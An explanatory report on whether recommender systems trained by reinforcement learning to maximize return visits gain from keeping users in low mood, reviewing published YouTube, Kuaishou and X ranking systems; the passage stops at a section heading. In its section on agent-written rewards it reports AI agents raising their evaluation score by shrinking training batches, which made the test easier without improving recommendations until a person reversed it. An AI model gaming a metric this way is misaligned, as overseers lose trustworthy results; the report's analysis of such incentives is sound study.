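# Recommender systems trained to maximize return visits, and whether they gain by keeping users in low mood

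## Background: click prediction, long-horizon training and the low-mood hypothesis

A recommender is a system that chooses and orders the items a user sees, such as the next video on YouTube, the posts in a feed on X or the rows of films on Netflix. Most recommenders predict how likely a user is to click on each item, or how long the user will watch it, and put the items with the highest predictions first. Some large platforms also use reinforcement learning (RL), which trains a system to choose actions that maximize reward summed over time. The reward is usually a measure of use, such as minutes watched or a quick return to the app.

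When a recommender is trained on later use, its reward depends partly on how recommendations affect the people who see them. People who put the phone down amused, angry or dejected may use it differently the next day, and an RL system can in principle learn from these differences. One worry is that low mood (a sad, flat or discouraged feeling that lasts hours to days, not a diagnosis of depression) makes people scroll longer or come back sooner. If so, a system rewarded for those outcomes would earn more reward by keeping its users in a low mood.

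### How a platform builds a feed

Kuaishou, a Chinese app for short videos and live streams, has published a good deal about its recommender. *Pantheon* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2025) explains that creators upload tens of millions of videos and streams a day, too many for the platform to score every one for every user in real time. *PROMISE* (2026), a later Kuaishou paper, reports more than 400 million daily users and about 50 billion interactions a day, or around 125 per person. The recommender therefore has to select videos and streams for each user in stages.

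Candidate generation, or retrieval, comes first. It cuts the pool to a few hundred items with a quick, rough comparison between a summary of the user and a summary of each item. A slower ranking model then takes user and item together and estimates several probabilities for each candidate: that the user will click, watch for a long time, comment and so on. Finally a formula merges those estimates into a single score, and the dozen or so items with the highest scores reach the screen. Cao and colleagues give a toy version of the formula, which begins like this (with the weights renamed *a* and *b*):

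Score = (1 + click probability)ᵃ × (1 + long-view probability)ᵇ + …

Suppose a news clip has a predicted click probability of 0.6 and a long-view probability of 0.2, while a documentary has 0.3 and 0.5. On these two terms alone, with both weights at 1, the documentary scores higher, 1.95 to 1.92. Raising *a* to 3 puts the news clip ahead, 4.9 to 3.3, without any change in the user or the predictions. According to Cao and colleagues, engineers at most platforms still choose such weights by hand, with help from tuning software and A/B tests (experiments that randomly assign users to two versions of a system and compare the results).

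Twitter, now X, published its own weights in 2023. According to CSMaP, a social media research centre at New York University, a like counted for half as much as a retweet, a reply for 27 times as much, and a reply that the post's author answered for 75 times as much. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University noted that predicted negative feedback, such as a tap on "not interested", also had a high weight, and that platforms change these numbers often. Social Media Today reported that X has since released newer code for a model that bases its predictions on the last 128 posts a user engaged with. That release appears to omit the weights, according to *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, a note from the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg.

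Ranking systems weight several behaviours because no single one represents satisfaction. He, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *An End-to-End Multi-objective Ensemble Ranking Framework for Video Recommendation*, found that new Kuaishou users follow creators at more than twice the rate of fully active ones. People respond to film and television clips by watching longer, and to music by liking, following and collecting. None of these behaviours records how users feel.

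Some newer systems merge the stages. *GenPage* (2026) describes a single model that constructs Netflix's whole home page, and Kuaishou's OneRec can generate a feed from start to finish. Most generative recommenders still only supply candidates to a ranker, according to *Better Rankers, Worse Retrievers* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026). Developers commonly finish training these models with RL, but that doesn't by itself mean the objective counts anything past the next item. In the set-up that Chen and colleagues study, the model proposes 16 candidates and earns a reward if one of them is the item the user chose next. The reward doesn't depend on what the user does after that.

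### Counting what happens later

To count later behaviour, engineers describe recommendation as a Markov decision process, a standard model of choices that follow one another under uncertainty. Kasirzadeh and Evans (2023), in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (tampering is their term for manipulating users' opinions to raise later engagement), set out its five parts. They fit a commuter with a video app open on the bus home. The state is what the system has on record: the videos the commuter has just watched or skipped, the time of day. The action is the next video. The reward is, say, the number of minutes watched. The transition gives the probability of each possible next state, since the commuter may finish the video, swipe on or put the phone away. Last comes the discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1 that sets how much future reward counts. Training looks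 for a policy, a rule for picking actions, that makes this sum as large as possible on average:

r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward from the current video, r₁ the reward from the next one, and so on. With γ = 0, only r₀ counts. If the reward is a click, the best policy is then to show whatever the user is most likely to click on, so the problem reduces to click prediction. This objective is short-sighted, or myopic. As γ approaches 1, later rewards count almost in full, and the objective has a long horizon.

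Suppose the commuter would watch 3 minutes of a prank clip and then 1 minute of each of the next ten videos. If shown the first part of a cooking series instead, the commuter would watch 2 minutes of it and 2 minutes of each of the next ten. At γ = 0, the prank clip scores higher, 3 to 2. At γ = 0.9, the cooking series scores higher, 13.7 to 8.9, and the order flips at about γ = 0.5. A longer horizon can therefore favour a video for the harmless reason that people stay interested.

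How far ahead a given γ reaches depends on what counts as a step. If each interaction is a step, a user with 125 interactions a day is 125 steps from the same time tomorrow. A reward 100 steps away keeps 37% of its value at γ = 0.99 but only 0.003% at γ = 0.9. If a step is instead a whole session, from opening the app to leaving it, γ = 0.9 covers roughly the next week.

The state in this model is only the system's record. The user state, meaning what is true of the user at that moment, includes a lot that the record misses. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students, Alice and Bob, who click on the same three articles about student politics, Alice because she cares about politics and Bob because his friends are in the pictures. Their records are identical, but their next clicks will probably differ. The record also misses mood. Mood may still shape what people do next, and recommendations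 may shape mood, so it could carry an effect from one video to a much later reward without appearing anywhere in the data.

### Three targets called "long-term engagement"

People use "long-term engagement" for at least three targets: time within a session, the return gap, and the chance that a user leaves permanently. The return gap is the time between the end of one session and the start of the next, and Kuaishou has used it as a reward in its own right. Someone who checks an app forty times a day for a minute each time has tiny return gaps but short sessions, while a user who spends three hours on it on Sunday and deletes it on Monday does well on session time and badly on the other two.

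Time spent in an app and continued use can change by different amounts. When He and colleagues deployed their new ranking model at Kuaishou, overall time in the app rose by 1.39%, while seven-day lifetime, a measure of continued use, rose by 0.196%.

When a user leaves permanently, the effect on the system's score depends on how the score is calculated. If it is the total of all users' minutes, it loses every minute that user would have watched, but if it is an average over the remaining users, it rises when a light user leaves. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) describes a related problem in which a recommender rewarded for predicting clicks correctly can score higher by driving away users who are hard to predict.

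Anyone who claims that recommenders gain from low mood therefore has to specify which training target it improves. A dejected user might scroll for an extra hour tonight, return no sooner tomorrow and be more likely to quit within a few months.

### The low-mood hypothesis

The hypothesis is a chain of three links, and all of them must hold:

1. Recommendations change mood. The choice of items moves some users into low mood, or keeps them there for longer than they would otherwise have stayed.
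2. Low mood raises the rewarded quantity. Users in low mood produce more of whatever the system earns reward for, be it session time or quick returns.
3. The training process can detect and exploit this. The effect leaves a trace in the data that is strong enough for training to find, and the system's choices shift accordingly.

Evidence for one link does little to support the others. Sad videos could make people sad, but sad people could then close the app and call a friend. Or low mood could prolong use, but by so little and so late that no training run could distinguish the effect from everything else that happens to a person in the meantime. Detecting the effect doesn't require measuring mood, since behaviour that goes with low mood, perhaps scrolling at two in the morning, might serve as a proxy. But training still has to connect a recommendation with a reward that arrives much later.

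It also matters whether a system follows a mood or causes it. If a woman opens the app after a break-up and watches sad songs to the end, a click predictor will serve her more of them, even at γ = 0, because people with her recent history tend to finish them. A man in a neutral mood might rather watch comedy. Suppose showing him sad clips reduces his watch time by *c* minutes now, but the low mood they cause adds *g* minutes at each later step. The system gains only if γg + γ²g + … is greater than *c*, which is impossible at γ = 0 because the sum is then zero.

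A recommender that only follows a user's mood can still do damage by accident. The sad songs may keep the woman low for longer, and a short-sighted system would keep recommending them. *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) reports a similar effect on preferences. In its simulation, an RL recommender drove users' tastes towards one spot, and a short-sighted recommender did so to a lesser degree. So if heavy users of a feed grow sadder, that alone doesn't show that the feed has a long-horizon objective, let alone that it has learned to make people sad.

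### Russell's argument

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, set out the general form of this worry in his book *Human Compatible* (2019). He argued that the way to maximize clicks is to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable", rather than to show people what they like. He reasoned that people with more extreme political views are more predictable, so an algorithm that maximizes clicks will learn to make people more extreme. In August 2019, Russell, Mark Nitzberg and Olaf Groth made the argument in *WIRED* and called for a regulator that would run trials of such algorithms before their release. CHAI's *Mark Nitzberg Publishes WIRED Article Advocating for an FDA for Algorithms* (2019) summarizes the proposal.

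The passage in the book has a gap, because an algorithm that maximizes only the chance of the next click gains nothing from making a user more predictable next month. The argument works only if the algorithm maximizes reward summed over time, and Russell's later versions come closer to saying so. *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* describes algorithms learning to manipulate people "in pursuit of their long-term objective", and Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, warns of a machine that gradually changes people's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. In an interview with the World Economic Forum (2022), Russell emphasized repetition, saying that hundreds of nudges a day, for days on end, can change someone a great deal. Kuaishou's 125 daily interactions per user come close to that rate.

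None of these passages is about mood. In Russell's mechanism, a system gains by changing users because changed users are easier to serve. The low-mood hypothesis also supposes that the system gains by changing users, but because users in low mood want more. Carroll and colleagues, including Russell, come closest to connecting the two ideas. They list moods, along with behaviours and preferences, among the things that long-horizon systems may shift in unwanted ways.

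zdgroff (2021), in *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, a forum post, accepted Russell's argument in principle and doubted that it described the algorithms of the day. Changing people is hard, the post reasoned, so any gain would drown in noise and in the far larger gain from showing people what they already want. (Recommenders have grown a good deal since 2021, so the point about noise may be weaker now.) One reply offered a simpler story, in which extreme posts get clicks today, a click-maximizer shows them for that reason, and any radicalizing is a by-product. The same person suggested a test: give the algorithm a choice between an item that people are very likely to click on and one that they are less likely to click on but that leaves them more polarized. The test carries over to mood. If a system regularly gave up watch time now for a sadder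 user later, it would be hard to pass off as a click predictor.

### Incentive, intent and harm

Here, an objective gives a system an incentive to produce an outcome if that outcome raises the reward, whether or not the system has learned to exploit this. *Real-time Indexing for Large-scale Recommendation by Streaming Vector Quantization Retriever* (2025) gives an example from Douyin, TikTok's Chinese counterpart. A model rewarded when users finish videos can score well just by favouring short ones, which lowers watch time even if nobody intends it. Douyin's engineers guard against this by checking watch time as well as impressions before they launch a change.

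Krueger and colleagues call an incentive present if a behaviour would raise performance, revealed if the system would learn that behaviour given enough capacity and training, and pursued if the system actually does it. If recommendations change mood and low mood raises later reward, a long-horizon objective makes the incentive to keep users in low mood present, but not necessarily revealed or pursued. Setting γ = 0 normally keeps such an incentive hidden, but in toy experiments by Krueger and colleagues, short-sighted learners began to give up present reward for future reward once an outer process kept copying the best performers. A platform that trains short-sighted models but keeps whichever version has the best retention (the share of users who come back within a set time) is running a loosely similar process.

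Intent is a stronger claim. Under the definition in *Strengthening the EU AI Act* (2023), a system has intent only if one can understand it as reasoning or planning about how a behaviour affects some objective. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) treats incentives, intent, covertness and harm as separate components of manipulation. A recommender could harm people by accidentally lowering their mood, or it could have a strong incentive to lower their mood but too little data to learn how. Carroll and colleagues wrote in 2022 that nobody had yet measured how much undesirable influence deployed recommenders have on preferences.

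## YouTube: what its published reinforcement learning systems reward

Google researchers have published several reinforcement learning recommenders since 2018. They tested most of them on YouTube and two on a very large, unnamed platform. The early systems earn reward for clicks and watch time, and some later ones also earn it for good survey answers or quick returns to the homepage. The systems count rewards over periods ranging from a few hours to a few days.

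### The REINFORCE candidate generator

The first of these systems picks candidate videos for YouTube's homepage and for the panel beside a playing video. *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System* (Chen, Beutel and colleagues, 2019) describes it as one of many candidate generators. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out that this role is narrow, because a separate ranker still builds the page.

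A neural network summarizes each user's watch history as a list of numbers, which it updates after every video. Its other inputs include the page, the device and the time. It uses all of these to assign a probability to each of several million videos, and these probabilities are the policy π. Mood isn't an input, though the time and the recent videos may contain some information about it.

Training uses REINFORCE, a standard policy-gradient algorithm, meaning one that adjusts the policy directly instead of first estimating the value of every option. When a user in state *s* has watched video *a*, the algorithm shifts the network's parameters by an amount proportional to

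R × ∇ log π(a | s)

∇ log π(a | s) is the direction that raises the video's probability fastest, and R is the total reward from that video onwards. The formula therefore raises a video's probability more if the user watched for two hours afterwards than if they watched for ten minutes, regardless of why they kept watching.

The paper describes the reward only loosely. It reflects "different user activities", and a video that the user doesn't click on gets zero reward. R is the sum of these rewards over 4 to 10 hours. Chen, Beutel and colleagues call this "long term", which is fair compared with a model that predicts clicks, but it covers about one evening. A low mood would therefore raise R if it kept someone on YouTube from eight until midnight, but not if it brought them back two days later.

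YouTube's system learns mostly from logs of what earlier recommenders showed, because every new trial needs a real user, whereas a chess program can play millions of games against itself. A video can look good in those logs just because the earlier recommenders showed it often. The paper illustrates this with ten items worth 1 to 10 points and an old recommender that favoured the worst ones. A learner that doesn't correct for how often each item was shown ends up giving the best item a probability of 4.5%, the same as the worst.

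The off-policy correction fixes this by multiplying each update by π(a | s) / β(a | s), where β is the probability that the old recommenders would have shown the video. Rarely shown videos then count for more, and in the ten-item example the learner learns to pick the best item. YouTube has no record of β, so a second output of the network estimates it. The engineers also cap the ratio at about 20, because a few chance successes could otherwise dominate training. Raising the cap to about 150 reduced watch time by 0.52%.

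A complete correction would go further and allow for all the later choices that the new policy would make, and for the situations into which it would lead users. Chen, Beutel and colleagues left those terms out because they make the estimates too noisy. R is thus the reward that followed a video while the old recommenders chose the rest of the evening. If one sad video lengthens the evening by itself, the update can pick that up. If it takes ten in a row, and the old recommenders rarely served ten in a row, the logs contain little to learn from. (The system keeps retraining on logs less than a day old, so a gradual drift towards such sequences remains possible.)

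The top-K correction accounts for YouTube showing a page of videos rather than one. If the system draws K videos from the policy, and π is the probability of drawing video *a* each time, the chance that *a* appears at least once is 1 − (1 − π)ᴷ. Training should raise this chance instead of π, which multiplies each update by K(1 − π)ᴷ⁻¹. With K = 16, the value YouTube used, the multiplier is 13.8 for a video with a probability of 1% and 0.56 for a video at 20%. Once a video is likely to make the page, training mostly stops raising its probability, and other good videos can catch up.

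In an A/B test, the top-K correction raised watch time by 0.85% but reduced the number of videos viewed by 0.16%. The off-policy correction had earlier raised the number of videos viewed by 0.53%, with no significant change in watch time. Chen, Beutel and colleagues took the extra videos as a sign that users were "getting more enjoyment". They counted both results as improvements, despite the drop in videos viewed with the top-K correction, and neither result includes users' opinions.

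The 0.85% gain comes from a better way of learning from the logs. Both versions in each test had the same reward, so the gain doesn't measure the benefit of a long horizon.

### SlateQ

*Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (Ie, Jain and colleagues, 2019) compares a long horizon with a short one. Its method, SlateQ, works in the ranker, so it affects which recommendations the user sees. It estimates the value of a slate, a set of recommendations shown together, counting both the immediate response and later engagement.

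Learning a separate value for every slate is hopeless, since there are about 6 × 10¹⁹ ways to pick and order ten videos out of a hundred. SlateQ makes two assumptions to get around this. The user picks at most one item from the slate, and what happens afterwards depends only on the item picked. The value of slate *A* is then a weighted sum over its items:

Q(s, A) = Σ P(i | s, A) × Q̄(s, i)

P is the probability that the user picks item *i*, which existing click predictors supply. Q̄ is the item's long-term value once the user has picked it, measured as the engagement with the item plus the discounted engagement that follows.

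Suppose a page offers a comedy clip and a lecture. The user picks the clip with probability 0.4, watches it for 5 minutes and later watches other videos for another 5. The user picks the lecture with probability 0.1, watches it for 15 minutes and later watches other videos for another 35. The slate is worth 0.4 × 10 + 0.1 × 50 = 9 minutes. A ranker that counts only the time spent on the chosen video puts the clip first, because 0.4 × 5 = 2 minutes is more than 0.1 × 15 = 1.5, but SlateQ also counts the later viewing and puts the lecture first, with 0.1 × 50 = 5 minutes against 0.4 × 10 = 4 for the clip.

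Under the second assumption, SlateQ can't account for any effect that unclicked items have on what a person does next. A row of grim headlines, for example, may depress someone who clicks on none of them. Ie and colleagues accept that items people only glance at may influence them, but argue that the items they consume usually have much more influence.

SlateQ learns the item values from pairs of consecutive homepage visits. When a user clicks a video, the training target for that video is the engagement it produced plus the model's current estimate of the next page's value. That estimate includes the value of the page after it, so a video can get credit for engagement several visits later. The engineers cap the number of days in each user's record, but the paper doesn't give the number.

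They also discount by clock time, multiplying engagement after a gap *t* by γ raised to the power *t*/*c*, where *c* sets the time scale. The paper gives neither γ nor *c*. If γ were 0.9 and *c* were one day, 20 minutes of watching would count as 19.5 minutes after a gap of six hours and as 14.6 after three days. The objective therefore gives the system a mild incentive to shorten the gap between visits, even though the reward is engagement alone.

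In the live test on YouTube's homepage, SlateQ's estimate of long-term engagement replaced the ranker's prediction of immediate engagement. The other predictions in the ranking formula stayed the same, as did the inputs: the user's history, past responses and fixed attributes, and the features of each video. A small share of users got this version for three weeks. Their sessions were longer than the control group's, and the increase was consistent and statistically significant. The paper shows the size of the increase only in a chart.

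Since little else differed between the two versions, this is the clearest evidence in YouTube's papers that a longer horizon increases use, but it doesn't show how. Engagement time would rise whether SlateQ found series that people follow for days or videos that leave people restless and unable to stop.

### Survey answers in the reward

One way to tell these cases apart is to ask users. In *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction in a REINFORCE Recommender*, Christakopoulou, Xu and colleagues (2021) added survey answers to the reward in the REINFORCE design. A 2025 version, *Reward Shaping for User Satisfaction*, describes the same method and reports live results. Neither paper names the platform.

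In the surveys, people are asked to rate an item they recently consumed from one to five stars. About 2% respond, so only one interaction in thousands has a rating. Across more than two million rated interactions, people who had watched the same fraction of an item often gave it very different scores, so the ratings add information beyond how much people watched.

To fill the gaps, the engineers gave the network a second output, which learns from the answered surveys to predict the probability that a user would give an item four or five stars. For every item a user consumes, the system multiplies the engagement reward by this probability, or sets the reward to zero if the probability is below 0.75. A 30-minute video with a probability of 0.6 gets no reward, while a 10-minute video at 0.9 gets the equivalent of 9 minutes. Without the cut-off, the new reward reduced unsatisfying engagement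 but didn't significantly increase satisfying engagement.

The live test ran for over a month against a version with an engagement-only reward. Satisfying engagement rose by 0.23% and unsatisfying engagement fell by 0.93%. Both figures rely on another model's predictions of what users would have answered, but more direct measures were consistent with them. One- and two-star ratings fell by 1.89%, dislikes by 1.11%, and dismissals of recommended items by 3.03%.

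This partly addresses the worry about pure engagement, because hours of viewing that users would rate badly are no longer rewarded, at least where the model predicts the bad rating. It does less to address mood, because each survey covers only one item. A heartbroken user may give a sad song five stars and still feel worse after forty of them, and no survey records that change.

The formula also still includes engagement, so among well-rated items, those that keep people watching get the highest reward. If low mood makes people rate everything lower, the survey term discourages the system from depressing its users, but it doesn't if people in low mood give high ratings to items that match their mood.

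### The 2022 study of surrogates

A survey answer comes soon after the video, but it can take months to see whether someone becomes a regular visitor. In *Surrogate for Long-Term User Experience in Recommender Systems*, Wang, Sharma and colleagues (2022) looked for surrogates, meaning earlier behaviour that could stand in for that outcome. They don't name the platform either, but they all worked at Google, the platform serves billions of users, and they ran their live tests on a REINFORCE recommender like YouTube's.

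In 20 weeks of logs, about 46,000 of 2 million people who visited infrequently at the start (2.3%) were visiting frequently by the end. In a 40-week window, the median time to make this change was 14 weeks. An RL system rewarded only for this outcome would receive a reward for about one in 43 of these users, months after the recommendations that might have contributed to it. A system would have similar difficulty learning that low mood in March leads to more visits in June.

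Wang, Sharma and colleagues trained a model to predict who would become a frequent visitor from their first four weeks of behaviour. Given one person who did and one who didn't, the model ranked them correctly 69% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Among people with similar amounts of early activity, it was correct only 57% to 63% of the time. Consuming a variety of topics and returning to the homepage soon stood out as predictors, so the researchers turned each into a reward bonus.

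The variety bonus multiplies the original reward by

exp[5 × (D after − D before)]

D is the entropy of the user's last two weeks of consumption, −Σ *p* log *p*, where *p* is the share of items on each topic. It is higher when the user watches a wider range of topics. If someone has watched ten cooking videos and ten football videos, each on a single topic, the reward for a first astronomy video is 2.2 times its original value, and the reward for an eleventh football video is 0.99 times its original value.

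This might incidentally discourage long runs of sad songs. It would do less to discourage a mix of different kinds of sad content, because the topics are based on which items people consume one after another, and break-up songs and war reports would probably count as separate topics.

The homepage bonus multiplies a video's reward by 11 if the user returns to the homepage within a set time and watches enough of something there. If the original reward were minutes watched, a 3-minute clip followed by such a return would earn a larger reward than a 30-minute film without one. The paper does not give the time limit, and the formula does not require the user to have left the app, so this bonus, unlike Kuaishou's return-gap reward, may also reward returns within one session.

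Both bonuses worked as intended in live tests. The variety bonus improved retention and a measure of overall enjoyment, and its effect grew during the test. The homepage bonus increased visits, mostly among infrequent users, and the number of "satisfied consumptions".

All this rests on the assumption that more frequent visits show a better experience. Wang, Sharma and colleagues write that, as people's experience improves, "we imagine users will return to the platform more often". Even if that's true, more frequent visits don't necessarily mean that the experience has improved. People may also visit more often out of habit or because they have lost a job, and the logs would show the same increase.

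The study has some supporting evidence, since people who became frequent visitors raised their share of "high-quality" consumption from under 20% to 46%. But an item counts as high-quality if the user watches enough of it, so this measures engagement, and a sleepless person who finishes every video scores very well. The live tests are good evidence that rewarding these behaviours brings people back, but they can't show whether those people are satisfied.

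### The Learned Ranking Function

YouTube later used RL to train a replacement for the formula that combines predictions into a single score. *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes the replacement, a small network used first on the watch page, where a video plays beside further recommendations, and then on the homepage and in Shorts, YouTube's short-video feed. Its inputs are predictions of behaviours such as clicks and watch time, together with user data such as demographics and video data such as topic. With around 10,000 parameters, it can learn few subtle patterns in one person's moods, unless the predictions it receives already contain them.

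The system's main reward is satisfaction with watched videos. Wu and colleagues describe this reward as similar to the metric Christakopoulou and colleagues used in live tests, which combines engagement with predicted survey answers. Some form of survey-based reward has thus reached YouTube's main pages. The paper doesn't give the discount factor, but the network trains on records from the past few days, so its horizon can hardly be longer than that.

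The system also puts a value on leaving. Earlier methods for ranking slates typically assumed that someone who abandons a page brings no further reward. On YouTube that is wrong, because a person who ignores the watch page may open the homepage an hour later. The Learned Ranking Function estimates the reward that would follow if the user abandoned the page, and credits each video only with its lift, the reward expected after a click minus that baseline. It also assumes that people go down the list and at each video click, skip or give up. The best order then ranks videos by

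[click probability / (click probability + abandonment probability)] × lift

Suppose a user would bring in 12 units of reward later even after abandoning the page. A click on video A leads to 15 units and a click on video B to 13, and the fraction in front is 0.4 for A and 0.6 for B. If abandonment were worth zero, B would score higher, at 7.8 to 6. With the lift, A scores higher, at 1.2 to 0.6, because a click on A adds 3 units to what the user would have brought in anyway and a click on B adds only 1.

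On live traffic, setting the value of abandonment to zero increased the watch page's own contribution by 0.2% but lowered the overall metric by 0.46%, because the rest of YouTube lost more than the page gained.

Because the system subtracts the baseline, a video should get credit only for the extra use it causes, whether by lowering mood or in some other way, and not for time a dejected user would have spent on YouTube anyway. A video can still get credit for the effects of an existing mood, though, because the system learns the lift by comparing clicks with abandoned pages, and the users who clicked may have been in a different mood from those who left. The baseline also counts only activity on YouTube, so it leaves out the value of an early night or an evening with friends.

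The first version beat the old formula by 0.21% on a measure of long-term satisfaction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.38). Adding the model of clicks and exits raised that measure by a further 0.66% (0.60 to 0.72). Neither test isolates the effect of the horizon, because the first replaced the whole scoring method and the second changed only how the system models clicks and exits.

### Rewards that AI agents write

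By 2026, AI agents were writing some of YouTube's rewards. *Self-Evolving Recommendation System* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes agents built on Google's Gemini models that propose changes to the RL ranker on the watch page, write the code, train the new version and test it on live traffic. People supply the initial research idea and review the final metrics. The ranker's reward comes from behaviour within a session, and the agents can consider about 100 signals and combinations, including watch time, survey answers and retention.

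One agent searches user logs for patterns, such as whether people watch shared videos for longer, and rewrites the reward to match. It added a term for whether the user is actively engaging with content on the site, which raised a YouTube-wide metric by 0.05% and the page's own metric by 0.17%. The agents also spent two weeks adjusting four settings of the reward, which raised the two metrics by 0.05% and 0.21%. Engineers had tried for several months to find settings that improved both metrics and had found none.

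The reward covers only a session, but the agents promote versions that do well on business metrics that become available days or weeks later. This selection resembles the outer process in the toy experiments by Krueger and colleagues. A reward that brought people back by making them miserable could survive this process unless poor results on another metric ruled it out. The agents' instructions set limits on some metrics, but the paper specifies neither the targets nor the limits.

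The tests can also detect a change of 0.05% in YouTube-wide use or satisfaction. That weakens zdgroff's objection about noise, because an effect too small for a model to learn from individual histories may still show up in a comparison of millions of users.

Agents can also improve a metric without improving anything else. In *RecEvolve*, Pan, Rungta and colleagues (2026) used agents to modify a Google retrieval model that doesn't use RL. Giving more weight to videos that people watched for longer brought the largest gain in accuracy. The final model raised "user satisfaction" by 3.77% in a live test, but the paper doesn't define this metric and lists it among engagement and content metrics.

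In a separate session, the agents found that they could raise their score by training on batches of about 1,000 examples instead of 8,000. The model then had fewer wrong items to tell apart from the right one, which made the test easier without improving the recommendations. A person noticed and reversed the change. A reward that increased use by lowering mood would be harder to spot, because people really would be using the product more and the metrics under review would have gone up.

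| RL system | Reward | Horizon | Main inputs | Live result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE candidate generator (2019) | User activities; zero without a click | 4–10 hours | Watch history, page, device, time | Watch time +0.85% from the top-K correction |
| SlateQ (2019) | Engagement | Several visits, up to an unstated number of days | User history and attributes, video features | Significantly more engagement than a short-sighted ranker |
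| Survey-based reward (2021, 2025) | Engagement × predicted satisfaction | Discounted future reward; length unstated | Consumption history, time, device | Satisfying engagement +0.23%, unsatisfying −0.93% |
| Variety bonus (2022) | Original reward, higher for new topics | Two-week record of topics | As for REINFORCE, plus topic variety | Higher retention and enjoyment metric |
| Homepage bonus (2022) | Original reward × 11 after an early return | Unstated time limit for the return | As for REINFORCE | More visits, mostly from infrequent users |
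| Learned Ranking Function (2024) | Satisfaction with watched videos | A few days at most | Behaviour predictions, user and video data | +0.21%, then +0.66% on long-term satisfaction |
| Agent-written rewards (2026) | Mix of signals from a session | Session; selection on metrics from days or weeks later | User state and candidate videos | +0.05% across YouTube from each of two changes |

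## Kuaishou and other platforms: systems rewarded for return visits

Kuaishou's RLUR (Reinforcement Learning for User Retention) learns directly from how long users take to return, whereas YouTube's homepage bonus only multiplies an engagement reward. Cai, Zuo and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Reinforcing User Retention in a Billion Scale Short Video Recommender System*, and Kuaishou has launched it across its app. Spotify and Pinterest also train recommenders on later visits, using simpler methods, and Meta has trained one on later purchases.

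### What RLUR minimizes

A session on Kuaishou consists of a series of requests, each of which brings the user six videos. RLUR looks for a policy that makes a discounted sum of return gaps as small as possible:

T₁ + γT₂ + γ²T₃ + …

T₁ is the gap after the current session, T₂ the gap after the next one, and so on. Cai and colleagues set γ to 0.95, which worked better than the other values they tried.

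If a woman opens Kuaishou once a day, the gaps between her visits are about 24 hours each, and with a discount factor of 0.95 they total 24 / (1 − 0.95) = 480 hours. If she starts taking a second look an hour after the first, the gaps alternate between 1 hour and 23 hours, and the discounted total drops to about 234 hours. The drop is the same even if the second look lasts only ten seconds, and whatever her reason for taking it.

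The discount applies only between sessions. Within a session the discount factor is 1, because at 0.95 per request, a return gap forty requests away would keep only 13% of its weight, and the gaps after later sessions would keep almost none.

With γ = 0.95 between sessions, RLUR's effective horizon is 1 / (1 − 0.95), or 20 sessions. That is four days for someone who opens the app five times a day and almost three weeks for someone who opens it once a day. YouTube's first system added up rewards over 4 to 10 hours. A low mood that lasts two or three days fits within RLUR's horizon. If recommendations can cause such a mood, and the mood makes people come back sooner, RLUR's objective rewards causing it.

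### Eight weights per request

RLUR sets the weights for other models' predictions of how the user will respond to each candidate video. At every request it outputs eight weights between 0 and 4, one each for watch time, short views, long views, likes, follows, forwards, comments and visits to the creator's page. A video's score is the weighted sum of its eight predictions, and the system shows the user the six videos with the highest scores.

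Changing the weights can reverse the order of two videos, as with the news clip and the documentary earlier. RLUR can set new weights for each user after every six videos, and it also varies them slightly at random. It could affect a user's mood only by changing these eight weights.

Its inputs are the user's age, gender and location, statistics on past feedback, the 18 videos from the last three requests and the user's responses to them, the context of the request, and the features of the candidate videos. None of these records mood, though the responses to the 18 videos may give some indication of it.

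### Return time compared with a prediction

People stay away from an app for many reasons that have nothing to do with their feed, such as an exam or a long flight. To reduce this noise, RLUR divides each return gap by a predicted gap. A separate model estimates the probability *p* that the user will be back within a cut-off time, which the engineers set so that 60% of all gaps are shorter. The predicted gap is then

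(1 − p) × cut-off time

By Markov's inequality, the user's average gap can't be smaller than this, so it serves as a cautious estimate.

Suppose the cut-off is 10 hours. A student with *p* = 0.8 has a predicted gap of 2 hours, so a return after 3 hours counts as 1.5. A nurse with *p* = 0.2 has a predicted gap of 8 hours, so a return after 6 hours counts as 0.75. Lower is better, so the nurse's return is the better result even though it took twice as long.

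This division removes some of the credit for moods that users already had. If a user's late-night scrolling leads the model to predict a return by breakfast, a return at breakfast earns the system no extra credit. A mood that brings the user back earlier than predicted would still improve the score.

RLUR caps the ratio of actual to predicted return time at 3. The system can measure return time only when the user opens the app again, and Cai and colleagues don't say what it records for someone who never does. Under the cap, that user could count no worse than someone who took three times as long as predicted to return. A policy that brought most users back slightly sooner but drove a few away for good might therefore score well.

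The system also has separate policies for highly active and less active users, because highly active users have much shorter gaps between visits and different habits, and would otherwise dominate the training. If low mood brought highly active users back sooner but discouraged less active users from returning, the two policies could in principle learn opposite responses to it.

### A second critic for watch time

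The return gap arrives only once per session, often hours after the choices that may have affected it. RLUR therefore learns from a faster signal as well. The network that chooses the weights (the actor) trains against two critics, which are networks that estimate what will follow from a choice. One critic estimates future return time. The other estimates future engagement, plus a bonus for unfamiliar user histories that encourages exploration. Training adjusts the actor to minimize

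1.0 × predicted return time − 1.0 × predicted engagement

Cai and colleagues added an engagement term to RLUR because engagement is correlated with return time, so RLUR isn't purely a retention system. A low mood that lengthened sessions without bringing users back sooner would still improve the engagement term.

Engagement and return time both have a weight of 1.0, but they are measured on different scales. Engagement is the number of seconds watched plus the number of likes, follows, comments and shares, so one like counts as much as one second of viewing. Ten requests with a minute of viewing each add 600 points. The return-time ratio is at most 3 per session, and its discounted sum is at most 60. The paper mentions no rescaling of either term. If there was none, watch time may have had more influence on the policy than return time.

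Delayed rewards cause another problem because the policy has changed by the time a return gap is known. The engineers therefore give less weight to data from situations where the current policy would act very differently from the one that collected the data. This stabilizes training and probably makes it harder for the system to adopt untried behavior quickly.

### RLUR in simulation and in live use

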